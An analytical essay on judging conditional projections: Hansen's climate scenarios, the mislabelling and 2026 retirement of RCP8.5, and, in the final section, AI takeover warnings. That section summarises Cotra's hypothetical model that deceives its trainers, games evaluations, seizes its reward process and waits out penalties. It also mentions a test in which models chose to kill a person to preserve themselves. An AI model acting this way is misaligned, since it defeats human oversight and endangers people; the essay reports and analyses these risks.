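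Scenario A has the opposite problem, because its warming lagged behind its fast-growing forcing. Its forcing rose 97% faster than the real forcing, but its temperature rose only about 60% to 70% faster than the world's. Per unit of forcing, Scenario A therefore warmed less than the world did and Scenario B warmed more, although the same model produced both. Rerunning the model with the real forcing would avoid this problem, but that requires a working copy of the model. The researchers who reran Imperial's Covid model with a higher R0 had a working copy of that model.

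Rescoring also depends on a good record of the real inputs. Scientists know carbon dioxide levels well but are much less sure how far aerosols, the tiny particles in air pollution, have offset the warming. Estimates of how much Scenario B overstated the forcing rose from 5–10% in 2007 to 27% in 2020, partly because the later estimate covered more years. If the true figure had been 10%, the same 54% overestimate of warming would mean the model's response was 40% too strong, instead of 21%.

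Uncertain inputs also make the second test easier to pass. The projection in the IPCC's 2001 report is one of the 14 successes, but its skill score after the correction could be anywhere from −0.13, which is worse than assuming no change, to 0.98, which is almost perfect.

The test still provides evidence about Scenario A, even though its emissions didn't occur, because the same physics links forcing to warming in every scenario. The evidence is weaker for much higher levels of forcing, where the climate might respond differently.

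A corrected score also can't show whether a scenario was a sensible basis for planning. A city that had prepared for Scenario B would have expected about 50% more warming than it got, even if the model's physics had been perfect. Climate scientists therefore have to keep replacing their scenarios. Schmidt explains that each new set has to start from what has happened so far. Hansen's scenarios switched from observations to projections in 1984, and the newest ones do so in 2023.

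## How RCP8.5 came to be called business as usual

Hansen told the Senate in 1988 that the highest of his three scenarios was "business as usual". More than twenty years later, climate researchers began using the phrase for RCP8.5, the highest of the four pathways behind the warming projections in the IPCC's 2013 report. The phrase was accurate in that RCP8.5 assumes governments adopt no climate policy. But many people took it to mean that RCP8.5 was the most likely outcome without climate policy, which was never true.

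### Four pathways for climate models

Climate models use future greenhouse gas levels as an input. Energy modellers supply them using integrated assessment models, which calculate emissions from assumptions about population, income, technology and policy. By 2007 the scenarios in use were nearly ten years old and researchers wanted new ones. Hausfather (2019) explains in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that climate modellers needed them by 2010 to be in time for the next IPCC report, but full social and economic scenarios would take longer.

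The researchers therefore reversed the usual order. They picked four published scenarios with widely spaced radiative forcing and called them Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. Climate modellers could start using these at once, while energy modellers worked out what kinds of society might lead to each level of forcing. Each pathway is named for its forcing in 2100 relative to pre-industrial times, which is 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts per square metre.

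Climate modellers mainly needed a low, a middle and a high pathway, and the reasons behind each one were a secondary concern, according to RealClimate (2026). A very high pathway is useful to them because strong warming stands out from natural variability. Under RCP8.5, the IPCC's 2013 report projected warming of 4.3°C above pre-industrial levels by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, *Factcheck*, 2026).

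### Twelve billion people and ten times as much coal

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the assumptions behind the pathway. The population reaches 12 billion by 2100. Incomes grow slowly, to an average of about $20,000 a year in 2005 prices, and countries rely heavily on their own resources. The energy needed to produce a dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, about half the average rate since 1940. Over a century, that lowers energy use per dollar by 39%. The historical rate of about 1% a year would lower it by 63%, so an economy of the same size would need about 40% less energy.

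With so many people and so little improvement in efficiency, energy demand almost triples. Conventional oil becomes scarce, and renewable energy gets cheaper only slowly, by less than 10% each time capacity doubles. Coal use therefore rises almost tenfold by 2100, with some of the coal turned into liquid fuel. Other writers give a five- to sevenfold rise, probably because they count from a later year, when coal use was already higher.

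In 2011 this looked less strange than it does now. Global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, according to McSweeney and colleagues. A tenfold rise in coal use over a century requires average growth of about 26% per decade, roughly half the recent pace, though that growth would have to continue for ten decades. Some experts thought baseline scenarios were too hopeful. Roger Pielke Jr., later one of the best-known critics of RCP8.5, co-wrote a 2008 paper that called their assumptions about "spontaneous" moves to cleaner energy "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst" (quoted in Hausfather 2025, *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios*).

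### Two claims in one label

Many different futures are possible without climate policy. The designers of the RCPs chose RCP8.5 to represent the high end of them, at about the 90th percentile of published baseline scenarios. Hausfather puts the median baseline at the time at close to 7 watts per square metre and about 4°C of warming, compared with about 4.5°C for RCP8.5. Just before the 2015 Paris Agreement, the International Energy Agency and the research group Climate Action Tracker published lower baseline estimates, of 3.5°C and 3.6°C. So calling RCP8.5 the most likely outcome without policy overstated expected warming by roughly 0.5 to 1°C.

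Detlef van Vuuren, who led the paper introducing the four pathways, told Hausfather that RCP8.5 "was never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario". He explained that emissions get so high only if several factors all push them up, such as rapid population growth and heavy use of coal. If three independent factors each had a one-in-four chance of being high, all three would be high only one time in 64, while many combinations would give a middling total. The real factors are connected, so the true odds are different, but the reasoning still holds.

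Later modelling supports van Vuuren. In 2017 energy modellers published the postponed social and economic scenarios, which were based on five storylines about how societies might develop. Only one storyline could produce 8.5 watts per square metre, and it assumed a small population and very fast economic growth, almost the opposite of the original RCP8.5. The middle storyline reached 6.5 to 7.3 watts without climate policy.

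A scenario's percentile shows only how it compares with the others that modellers chose to publish, so a scenario at the 90th percentile doesn't have a 10% chance of being exceeded. As *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) points out, nobody designed the published scenarios to be equally likely. Direct estimates of the probability differ widely. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 at 35%. Even at 35%, emissions would more likely stay below RCP8.5 than exceed it.

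People sometimes use "business as usual" to mean the most likely future, taking possible climate policy into account. Applying the term to RCP8.5 in this sense is a stronger claim than calling it the most likely future without policy. If RCP8.5 has a 5% chance without climate policy, and there is a 50% chance that governments adopt none, then its overall chance is about 2.5%, plus the small chance that governments adopt policy and it happens anyway.

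### How the label spread

The IPCC used the phrase "business as usual" long before RCP8.5 existed. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, trace it to the panel's first report in 1990, whose business-as-usual scenario had 10 watts per square metre of forcing in 2100. The IPCC's next major set of scenarios came ten years later, in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The *Special Report* rejected choosing a single scenario as "neither desirable nor possible". It gave no probabilities, and it emphasised four scenarios so that nobody would treat a middle one as the best guess. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policy analysts would then have to work out the probabilities themselves.

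All the scenarios in that older set were baselines, so researchers had several futures without climate policy to choose from. Of the four RCPs, only RCP8.5 came from a model run without climate policy. That made it the obvious choice for showing the consequences of doing nothing, which is probably the main reason the label stuck. Richard Moss and colleagues, who planned the RCPs, had tried to prevent this. They warned in 2010 that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other three, because each pathway came from a different model with different assumptions about society.

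Riahi and colleagues, who developed the scenario, also called RCP8.5 "a relatively conservative business as usual case", in a sentence that also lists its low incomes, high population and high energy demand. They meant a case towards the high end of the baselines, but other researchers repeated the label without the qualification. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

According to Hausfather, "hundreds" of papers went on to call RCP8.5 business as usual, and he blames a breakdown in communication. Energy modellers knew how RCP8.5 compared with other baselines, but climate modellers mostly worked with its gas concentrations. The social and economic scenarios that would have supplied the missing context came out about five years late. Glen Peters, an energy researcher in Norway, told Hausfather that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers on either side understood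 why both sets of scenarios existed. Pielke and Ritchie give a similar explanation in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment* (2020). They say that researchers in different fields wanted different things from the same scenarios, and that people confused pathways meant for exploration with pathways meant for policy.

Michael Liebreich, who founded the research firm New Energy Finance, gives a much larger number. In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* (2026), he reports that 105,000 papers in Google Scholar mention RCP8.5 and suggests that perhaps most of them use it inappropriately. But his figure includes papers that criticise the scenario or use it to test a model, so it measures how popular RCP8.5 was rather than how often researchers mislabelled it.

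Two papers show how differently researchers used the phrase "business as usual." The 2020 review *How will air quality effects on human health, crops and ecosystems change in the future?* calls RCP8.5 business as usual "with continued reliance on fossil fuels" and no specific climate policies, which is a fair description of the scenario's assumptions. The South Korean study *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors* (2021) says that RCP8.5 is what happens if current emissions continue, but emissions in RCP8.5 roughly triple by 2100.

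The South Korean study also treats the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 as the effect of climate policy, which is the comparison Moss and colleagues had warned against. By Liebreich's figures, the population in 2100 is 12.3 billion in RCP8.5 and 8.7 billion in RCP4.5. Part of the difference in warming therefore comes from the 3.6 billion extra people in RCP8.5, not from climate policy. Riahi and colleagues had made a sounder comparison by keeping the population and general storyline of RCP8.5 and adding limits on emissions, which brought forcing down to 6, 4.5 or 2.6 watts per square metre.

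Liebreich says that the US government's National Climate Assessment also compared costs under RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 to put a value on climate action. In *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, a set of 2021 letters in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, scientists who defended the Assessment replied that it did not call RCP8.5 business as usual. Both statements can be true, because analysts can use a scenario as their baseline without calling it business as usual, and the comparison is just as misleading without the label.

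There is a similar disagreement about the IPCC. Pielke and Ritchie say that the panel labelled RCP8.5 as its only business-as-usual scenario. In one of the letters, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and a colleague say that recent IPCC reports don't use the term. The two sides may have had different reports in mind. By 2022 the IPCC had stated explicitly, in a passage Hausfather quotes, that RCP8.5 does "not represent a typical 'business-as-usual' projection".

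Outside research, the label reached business leaders through *Risky Business*, a report on the economic costs of climate change whose funders included Michael Bloomberg and Henry Paulson. The report called RCP8.5 "the closest to a business-as-usual trajectory", according to *Climate Cooking*, a blog post about Pielke's criticisms. Journalists used the phrase too, even when they were reporting doubts about the scenario. *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, an Inside Climate News article about two experts who wanted people to stop treating RCP8.5 as business as usual, explained that the scenario was meant to show policymakers a "business as usual" world.

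### Coal reserves and cumulative emissions

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 assumed in RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely", as McSweeney and colleagues report. They also questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to make it possible. Without enough coal, the scenario couldn't happen even in a world with no climate policy. Estimates of recoverable coal can rise when prices rise or mining methods improve, so this doesn't prove that RCP8.5 was impossible, but it is strong evidence against calling it the most likely outcome.

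Coal use since then also casts doubt on the coal assumption. Liebreich says the assumption requires coal use to grow about sevenfold between 2015 and 2100, again about 26% per decade, but that it grew by less than 10% between 2015 and 2025. This is weaker evidence about a world without policy, because governments adopted climate policies in those years, which may explain some of the shortfall.

In a January 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They restated their case with Piers Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), after the designers of the newest scenarios had dropped emissions that high. They argued that RCP8.5 was never the most likely outcome, even in a world that ignored climate change, and that it had since become less plausible as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. The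 objection to the label depends only on the first claim. Most baselines available in 2011 had lower emissions, so calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" would have been wrong then even if emissions had gone on to follow it exactly.

Later that year Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario's usefulness. Woodwell Climate's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, an announcement from their own institute, says that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 was also the closest of the four pathways to emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Total emissions are a reasonable measure because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere and warming depends mostly on the total.

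But a running total is slow to show a change in direction. Suppose a scenario's emissions grow by 2% a year for 15 years, while real emissions follow the same path for eight years and then stop growing. By the fifteenth year, the real running total is only 4% lower. Yet if both trends continue for another 30 years, the scenario's annual emissions will be more than double the real ones. Similarly, according to McSweeney and colleagues, real emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened, and have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade.

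Liebreich calls the 1% match "a statistical trick" because a one-off upward correction to estimates of land-use emissions hid slower growth in energy emissions. That is too harsh if the new land-use estimates were better. But he is right that the match is weak evidence about later decades, because the huge growth in emissions in RCP8.5 comes from burning fossil fuels. Schwalm and his co-authors showed that RCP8.5 described total emissions well up to 2020. Their claim about 2050 was a forecast that depended on emissions after 2020, and the match can't show that RCP8.5 was the most likely path to 2100.

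Another defence of RCP8.5 is that natural feedbacks, such as thawing permafrost, could produce very high forcing from lower emissions. Hausfather describes tests in which researchers gave climate models RCP8.5's emissions and let the models calculate how much carbon dioxide stayed in the air. Forcing in 2100 averaged 8.75 watts instead of 8.5, but getting from the median baseline of 7 watts to 8.5 would take an increase about six times as large. Feedbacks that the models left out could add more. Feedbacks are a good reason to study high forcing, but they don't make the emissions in RCP8.5 any more likely.

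### How much the mistake mattered

In 2021, Pielke and Ritchie called the misuse of scenarios "one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity" of the century so far, and compared it to cancer research that had used a misidentified cell line. Chris Field, who directs Stanford's Woods Institute for the Environment, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, replied in a letter in Issues in Science and Technology. They called the description of RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway, with fossil fuels and no climate policy, "100% accurate", even if it wasn't the most likely high-emissions pathway.

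Pielke and Ritchie define business as usual as the most likely future if nobody acts to change it, which makes the label wrong for RCP8.5. The label is right if the term means a future without climate policy, as Field and McNutt use it. But Field and McNutt also say that until recently it was reasonable to expect a future without policy to be one of continuing high emissions, "namely RCP8.5". That is a claim about likelihood, which goes beyond their definition, and the published baselines didn't support it.

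Field and McNutt also argue that the world is moving away from RCP8.5 partly because scientists' warnings led to new technology and policies. This is probably partly true. Van Vuuren told Hausfather that RCP8.5 had become less likely since 2011 because of climate policies and the falling cost of solar and wind power. But policy doesn't explain the whole gap between RCP8.5 and current expectations. Part of that gap is the difference between 8.5 watts per square metre and the median baseline of 7, which existed before any of those policies.

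Pielke and Ritchie's comparison with cancer research goes too far. A study of the wrong cells can give false results about breast cancer, whereas a simulation of RCP8.5 can correctly show how the climate would respond to 8.5 watts of forcing, whether or not that happens. In the second letter, a scientist at Columbia University and NASA agreed that calling RCP8.5 business as usual was "sloppy wording" and should stop. She was still using the scenario to study what happens as the Earth passes certain temperatures, because a world passing 1.5°C looks much the same whether it is heading for 3°C or something hotter.

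Gavin Schmidt was also willing to drop the phrase, but wrote on RealClimate (2020) that doing so was "just not very substantive". He suggested judging the problem by how much of the affected papers would need rewriting, from a sentence or two to everything. A study of how clouds or oceans respond to strong warming would probably need only a sentence changed. A study that used RCP8.5 to estimate the cost of doing nothing would need a new baseline and new calculations, because its main result depends on the claim that doing nothing would lead to RCP8.5.

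## The retirement of RCP8.5 in 2026

By 2026, climate modellers had spent about 15 years using scenarios that reach 8.5 watts per square metre. On 7 April that year, Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the next set, which left such scenarios out. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the 2017 successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. President Donald Trump called the decision an admission that the projections had been wrong, while others welcomed it as a result of climate action.

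### The new range

Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if it has a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They describe plausibility as "a subjective judgment" and warn that real emissions might fall outside their range. Their judgement also depends on the scenarios' assumption that climate change does not affect society, which matters most for the highest scenarios.

The scenario designers also raised the bottom of the range. In SSP1-1.9, the lowest of the previous scenarios, global emissions fall rapidly from 2020. Real emissions kept rising, and the designers now think it is too late to avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. Schmidt remarks that people seem less bothered by the low scenarios that no longer look plausible. But anyone who counts RCP8.5 as a failed prediction because emissions came in below it should say the same of SSP1-1.9, which emissions have exceeded.

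The designers released the final emissions data on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the new and old scenarios through the same simple climate model. The table gives his central estimates of warming since the late 19th century.

| Scenario | What happens | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
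| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then deep cuts | 2,566 | 2.8°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then cuts | 1,757 | 2.3°C |
| Low | Cuts that probably keep warming below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C |
| Low-to-Negative | Slower cuts, then large-scale CO₂ removal | 384 | 1.7°C |
| Very Low | The fastest cuts still judged plausible | 310 | 1.6°C |
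| *Old highest (SSP5-8.5)* | Heavy fossil fuel use, no climate policy | about 7,600 | 4.6°C |
| *Old lowest (SSP1-1.9)* | Rapid cuts from 2020 | about 110 | 1.5°C |

The new High scenario has half the total emissions of SSP5-8.5. The highest scenarios in the three previous sets all produced between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming in this model, so this is the first large drop in the highest scenario.

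The new set also has no scenario without climate policy. Medium keeps existing policies and High weakens or abandons them, so both start with climate policies in place. Schmidt explains that early scenarios could sensibly assume no climate policy, but governments have since acted, "and so 'business' is no longer 'usual'".

### The claim that a prediction had failed

The Trump administration had objected to RCP8.5 on better grounds a year earlier, in an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which the president signed in May 2025. As McSweeney and colleagues show, the order describes RCP8.5 as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions about coal, and notes that scientists have warned against "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome". That is true, and many climate scientists had made the same complaint about the "business as usual" label.

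But the order cites agencies' use of RCP8.5 to assess the effects of climate change in a "higher" warming scenario as an example of using science in a "highly misleading manner". That is a normal use for a worst case. It becomes misleading only if an agency also presents the worst case as likely, and the passage gives no example of that.

On 16 May 2026 Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He presumably meant the IPCC, which doesn't produce scenarios and had published no such statement. The scenarios came from researchers working under the World Climate Research Programme, a separate international body. They had said that very high emissions were no longer plausible, which is not an admission that they had once predicted them. Several news outlets repeated the mistake. McSweeney and colleagues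 quote The Australian as reporting that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts", although the designers had put their draft through public review.

Fact-checkers responded quickly. The Associated Press (2026) said that the post distorted the science and the projections. FactCheck.org asked the White House what the president had meant, and a spokeswoman replied that climate activists continued to be "Wrong! Wrong! Wrong!" and Trump "Right! Right! Right!" In FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (2026), the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe says that scenarios are "'what-if' pictures of the future" and not predictions. This is a good answer to Trump, who was writing about the scenario itself, but a weaker one to critics who fault researchers for treating RCP8.5 as the expected future, which the fact-check acknowledges some did.

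Trump returned to the subject on 23 November, after international climate talks had failed. According to Raw Story's *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant* (2026), he wrote that activists had always described their "Extreme Climate Science assumptions" as settled, and that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" the earlier science. In *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, Yandell (2026) found that this had not happened and that he was most likely distorting the same scenario update. Trump had named the scenario in May, but by November he had extended his claim to climate science in general. Nothing in the new scenarios contradicts the physics that links emissions to warming.

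### Changes to US government assessments

Federal agencies have used similar arguments. In 2025 the Department of Energy released a report to support rescinding the endangerment finding, the legal basis for US regulation of greenhouse gases. More than 85 scientists complained that the report portrayed high-end scenarios such as RCP8.5 "as failed predictions" to suggest that people had exaggerated the risks. The Environmental Protection Agency rescinded the finding in February 2026, but said in its final rule that it was no longer relying on the report because of concerns commenters had raised.

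The new scenarios led more directly to a proposal to amend the Fifth National Climate Assessment, the US government's main report on how climate change affects the country, published in 2023. The US Global Change Research Program, which produces the assessments, made the proposal on 25 August 2026. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila report in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that the amendment would add caveats calling the worst-case projections "implausible". Frazin (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*, quotes an instruction that agencies should not treat these scenarios as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant".

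Most of that list is reasonable. The climate scientist Bob Kopp asked the government to withdraw the whole amendment, but in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Kopp, 2026) he agreed that very high scenarios are not expected, likely, central, baseline or business-as-usual futures. He left "policy-relevant" out of the points he accepted. That term is the problem with the instruction, because a very unlikely outcome can still matter to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall.

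Kopp's other objections were mostly about procedure. He wanted the next assessment's authors to weigh the new research on scenarios, with the usual peer review. Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026) reports similar doubts about whether the proposal followed the rules for influential government science. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment*, the California Attorney General's Office opposed the amendment as an attempt to play down climate change and noted that the administration had already removed the assessments from federal websites. In early September the amendment was still a proposal.

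### Did the world change course?

Many people who welcomed the new scenarios credited climate action. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) says that dropping RCP8.5 "reflects real progress in global climate action". The University of Melbourne's *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* explains the change by saying that "we've avoided the worst-case scenario". Critics replied that there had been little to avoid. *RCP8.5*, a commentary from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says the scenario "was never plausible" as a picture of a world without climate policy.

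Two of the scenarios' designers have made statements about RCP8.5 that seem to conflict but can both be true. Chris Smith told McSweeney and colleagues that it had not been implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". Van Vuuren told them that it has "never been a likely outcome". An outcome with a one-in-twenty chance is unlikely but not negligible, and 15 years of cheaper solar power and new policies could then have made it negligible.

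The claim that RCP8.5 was never plausible is harder to reconcile with Smith's account, and it rests mainly on coal. A reader commenting on Schmidt's post quotes an article in which Roger Pielke Jr. writes that a scenario "requiring five times proven coal reserves is not plausible by any standard". But reserves can grow when prices rise or mining improves. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that even their new High scenario burns considerably more fossil fuel than today's reserves contain, though much less than estimates of all the fuel in the ground. Pielke replied to the reader that he considers the theory behind this flawed too. He therefore applies his test consistently, but it would also rule out the High scenario, which has half the emissions of SSP5-8.5.

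Part of the change comes from the passage of time and needs neither explanation. Van Vuuren compared the scenarios to estimates of when a driver will arrive. At the start of a long journey, the driver has to allow for traffic jams that may not happen, and the range of possible arrival times shrinks as the journey goes on. Emissions since 2011 have been lower than in RCP8.5, and 15 fewer years remain to catch up, so he says the highest plausible path would "automatically" be lower now. This also helps explain why the range narrowed at both ends.

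The passage of time can't explain why emissions took a lower path than RCP8.5, though. Working out how much of the change was progress requires an estimate of where emissions would have gone without it.

### 0.7°C or 1.7°C

In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather and colleagues start from the range of baseline scenarios in the database for the IPCC's 2022 report. On average these lead to about 3.5°C of warming in 2100. An early version of the Medium scenario, which represents current policies, led to 2.8°C. The difference is

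3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C

RCP8.5 led to about 4.5°C, so using it as the baseline gives

4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7°C

The extra degree is the difference between RCP8.5 and the average baseline, so climate action didn't remove it. Crediting climate action with the full 1.7°C repeats the mistake of the dam engineer's friends, who counted the whole gap between projection and outcome as harm averted. On these figures, that overstates the progress by a factor of nearly two and a half. A critic who blames the whole 1.7°C on a bad scenario makes the opposite mistake and overlooks the 0.7°C of progress.

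Hausfather and colleagues call the true baseline "inherently unknowable", and other reasonable choices give different answers:

| Starting point | Warming in 2100 | Later estimate for current policies | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.5°C | 2.8°C | 1.7°C |
| Common expectation around 2010 | about 4°C | 2.8°C | about 1.2°C |
| Climate Action Tracker's estimate in 2015 | 3.6°C | 2.6°C | 1.0°C |
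| Average baseline in the 2022 database | about 3.5°C | 2.8°C | about 0.7°C |
| Same baseline, final Medium scenario | about 3.5°C | 2.9°C | about 0.6°C |

The second row starts from about 4°C, the warming that Hausfather says many researchers in the late 2000s and early 2010s expected under existing policies. This may be a better guide to expectations when RCP8.5 was new. Many of the baselines in the 2022 database are more recent, and some already include part of the fall in clean energy costs. Hausfather and colleagues say this probably makes 3.5°C slightly too low as a baseline for 2011, in which case 0.7°C understates the progress since then. But even with a starting point of 4°C, half a degree of the 1.7°C does not represent averted warming.

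The smaller figure also reflects causes other than climate policy. Clean energy would probably have become somewhat cheaper without the Paris Agreement, though governments helped to make it cheaper. Hausfather and colleagues give the example of solar power, which benefited from US government research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and more recently huge Chinese investment. Some of these governments wanted energy security or new industries as much as lower emissions. Subtracting one scenario from another can't separate these causes.

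The 0.7°C is a reduction in the warming that researchers expect in 2100 if current policies stay in place, so it is not yet secure. In the High scenario, where governments abandon those policies and clean technology develops more slowly, warming reaches 3.3°C, which would cancel roughly two-thirds of that reduction.

### Why the designers kept a high scenario

Van Vuuren and colleagues asked energy modellers to make the High scenario "as high as plausible", and expected people to consider it less likely than the middle scenarios. In the version they chose, nationalism revives, countries put up trade barriers, and international cooperation on climate collapses. Solar panels and batteries might also stop getting cheaper if their materials become scarce. They say that High is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios. Many users of RCP8.5 had missed a similar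 warning about that scenario.

They wanted it partly to study what happens if climate policy fails, including how extreme the weather would get and whether known ways of adapting would still work. A planner may need those answers even if failure is unlikely. E&E News' *The worst case climate scenario is gone* quotes an expert who compares this to insurance, which people buy to protect themselves "not from the likely outcomes but from the worst-case outcomes".

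High temperatures are also more likely than high emissions, because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond. In Hausfather's runs of the Medium scenario, warming in 2100 has a 5–95% range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C. There is about a 3% chance that it reaches 4°C by then, and a 25% chance by 2150. Under the High scenario, the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 is about 60%. So a city has good reason to study what 4°C would be like, even if nobody will ever burn as much coal as RCP8.5 assumes.

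Climate modellers also have technical reasons to use high-emissions scenarios. For the IPCC's last report, they described worlds at 2°C, 3°C and 4°C of warming by averaging the models that reached each temperature. Schmidt explains that enough models reached 3°C and 4°C only under SSP5-8.5. Strong warming also gives clearer estimates of how sensitive a crop or a river is to heat.

Schmidt's other example is the Greenland ice sheet. When researchers ran ice sheet models with the warming from RCP8.5, none of them melted the ice as fast as it is melting now. If a model responds too weakly, giving it too much warming may produce a more realistic result than giving it the right amount. This calls for caution, because the two errors may no longer cancel in 2100. Fixing the ice sheet models would be better, but until then the high scenario at least shows what faster melting might do.

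The lower ceiling needn't prevent this kind of research. Sarofim argued in *Certainties and Uncertainties* that researchers need simulations of a very hot world to estimate how damage grows with temperature. He said they could either keep RCP8.5 or run the other scenarios further into the future. The designers chose the second option and asked modellers to continue every scenario to at least 2150. According to Schmidt, the High scenario reaches 8.5 watts per square metre only about 20 years later than RCP8.5.

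Medium may now be the scenario people are most likely to misread. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that it "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario", because it holds policies at their 2025 level for the rest of the century and governments will probably change them. But it is the only scenario in the set that continues current policies. Pielke has already suggested that the range from Medium-to-Low up to Medium could serve as a baseline, though he notes that Medium is warmer than other projections of current policies. If governments strengthen their policies and the world warms by less than 2.9°C, people may well call Medium a failed forecast too.

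## AI warnings about what happens without countermeasures

Climate researchers publish the emissions behind each of their scenarios, so anyone can check later how closely the world followed it. People who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe also attach conditions, but they state them in words, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a company took "specific countermeasures". Some of them have also made dated forecasts of how fast AI will improve, which are much easier to check.

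### Cotra's three assumptions

In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022). By transformative AI she meant AI that speeds up science and technology enough to create a radically different world. She argued that AI systems would more likely than not take over if three assumptions all held:

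- Companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- The training methods of the time, applied to bigger models and harder tasks, are enough to produce such models.
- Companies work hard to make models behave well day to day, but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra found the assumption about training methods plausible. She made the other two assumptions "not because I believe they are true" but to work out what would happen if companies made no special effort, and she set aside how people would respond to warning signs. Her argument is therefore a no-intervention projection, like the projection of 510,000 deaths in Report 9, though her baseline includes ordinary safety work.

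Ajeya Cotra illustrates the warning with an invented company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Magma's staff reward Alex for results they like, but they make mistakes, so Alex sometimes gets more reward by telling them what they want to hear than by telling the truth. Alex also comes to understand how its training works, so it learns to look trustworthy in every test and to deceive people when that gets more reward. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work, and they advance technology so fast that the staff can't follow what the copies are doing. Eventually the copies can get more reward by seizing control of the reward process than by doing their work. If Magma catches and penalises an early attempt, Alex learns to wait for a better opportunity.

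Cotra's baseline of obvious precautions includes rewarding good behaviour, looking for bad behaviour and retraining the model to remove it. Going further would mean, for example, giving feedback on a model's internal computation as well as its behaviour, or finding ways to supervise models that reliably keep up as they become more capable. A company that only ran more of the usual tests would still meet Cotra's condition, but one that relied on either of these methods would not.

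Companies have since begun to look for the behaviour Cotra described. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) mentions a hypothetical scenario built by Anthropic in which several AI models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Such a test goes beyond everyday safety, but it is a countermeasure only if the company responds with something better than penalizing the behaviour. Nobody can tell whether Cotra's whole condition holds until someone has a model that could defeat humanity. No deadline has passed either, since she wrote that transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 15 to 30 years.

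Cotra worried that her assumptions would come true. She expected competition to push companies and governments to race, and the least cautious of them to pull ahead. Ferguson's team, by contrast, thought their no-intervention condition was very unlikely to hold.

### The condition in a book title

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put a condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their full claim, which Lawfare quotes in a review, is narrower. They write that if someone builds a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task) "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with something like today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

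The title leaves out the full sentence's conditions about techniques and understanding. If researchers found a much better method, built a superintelligence with it and everyone survived, the title would be false but the full sentence would not. When Soares was asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he included both conditions in his answer.

The phrase "anything remotely like" is vague. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence in 2035 with descendants of today's methods and nine more years of safety research, and nobody dies. A critic would say the prediction had failed because its condition was met, while a defender would say the research had changed the techniques. Yudkowsky and Soares could prevent this argument by saying beforehand how much the techniques would have to change for the prediction to no longer apply.

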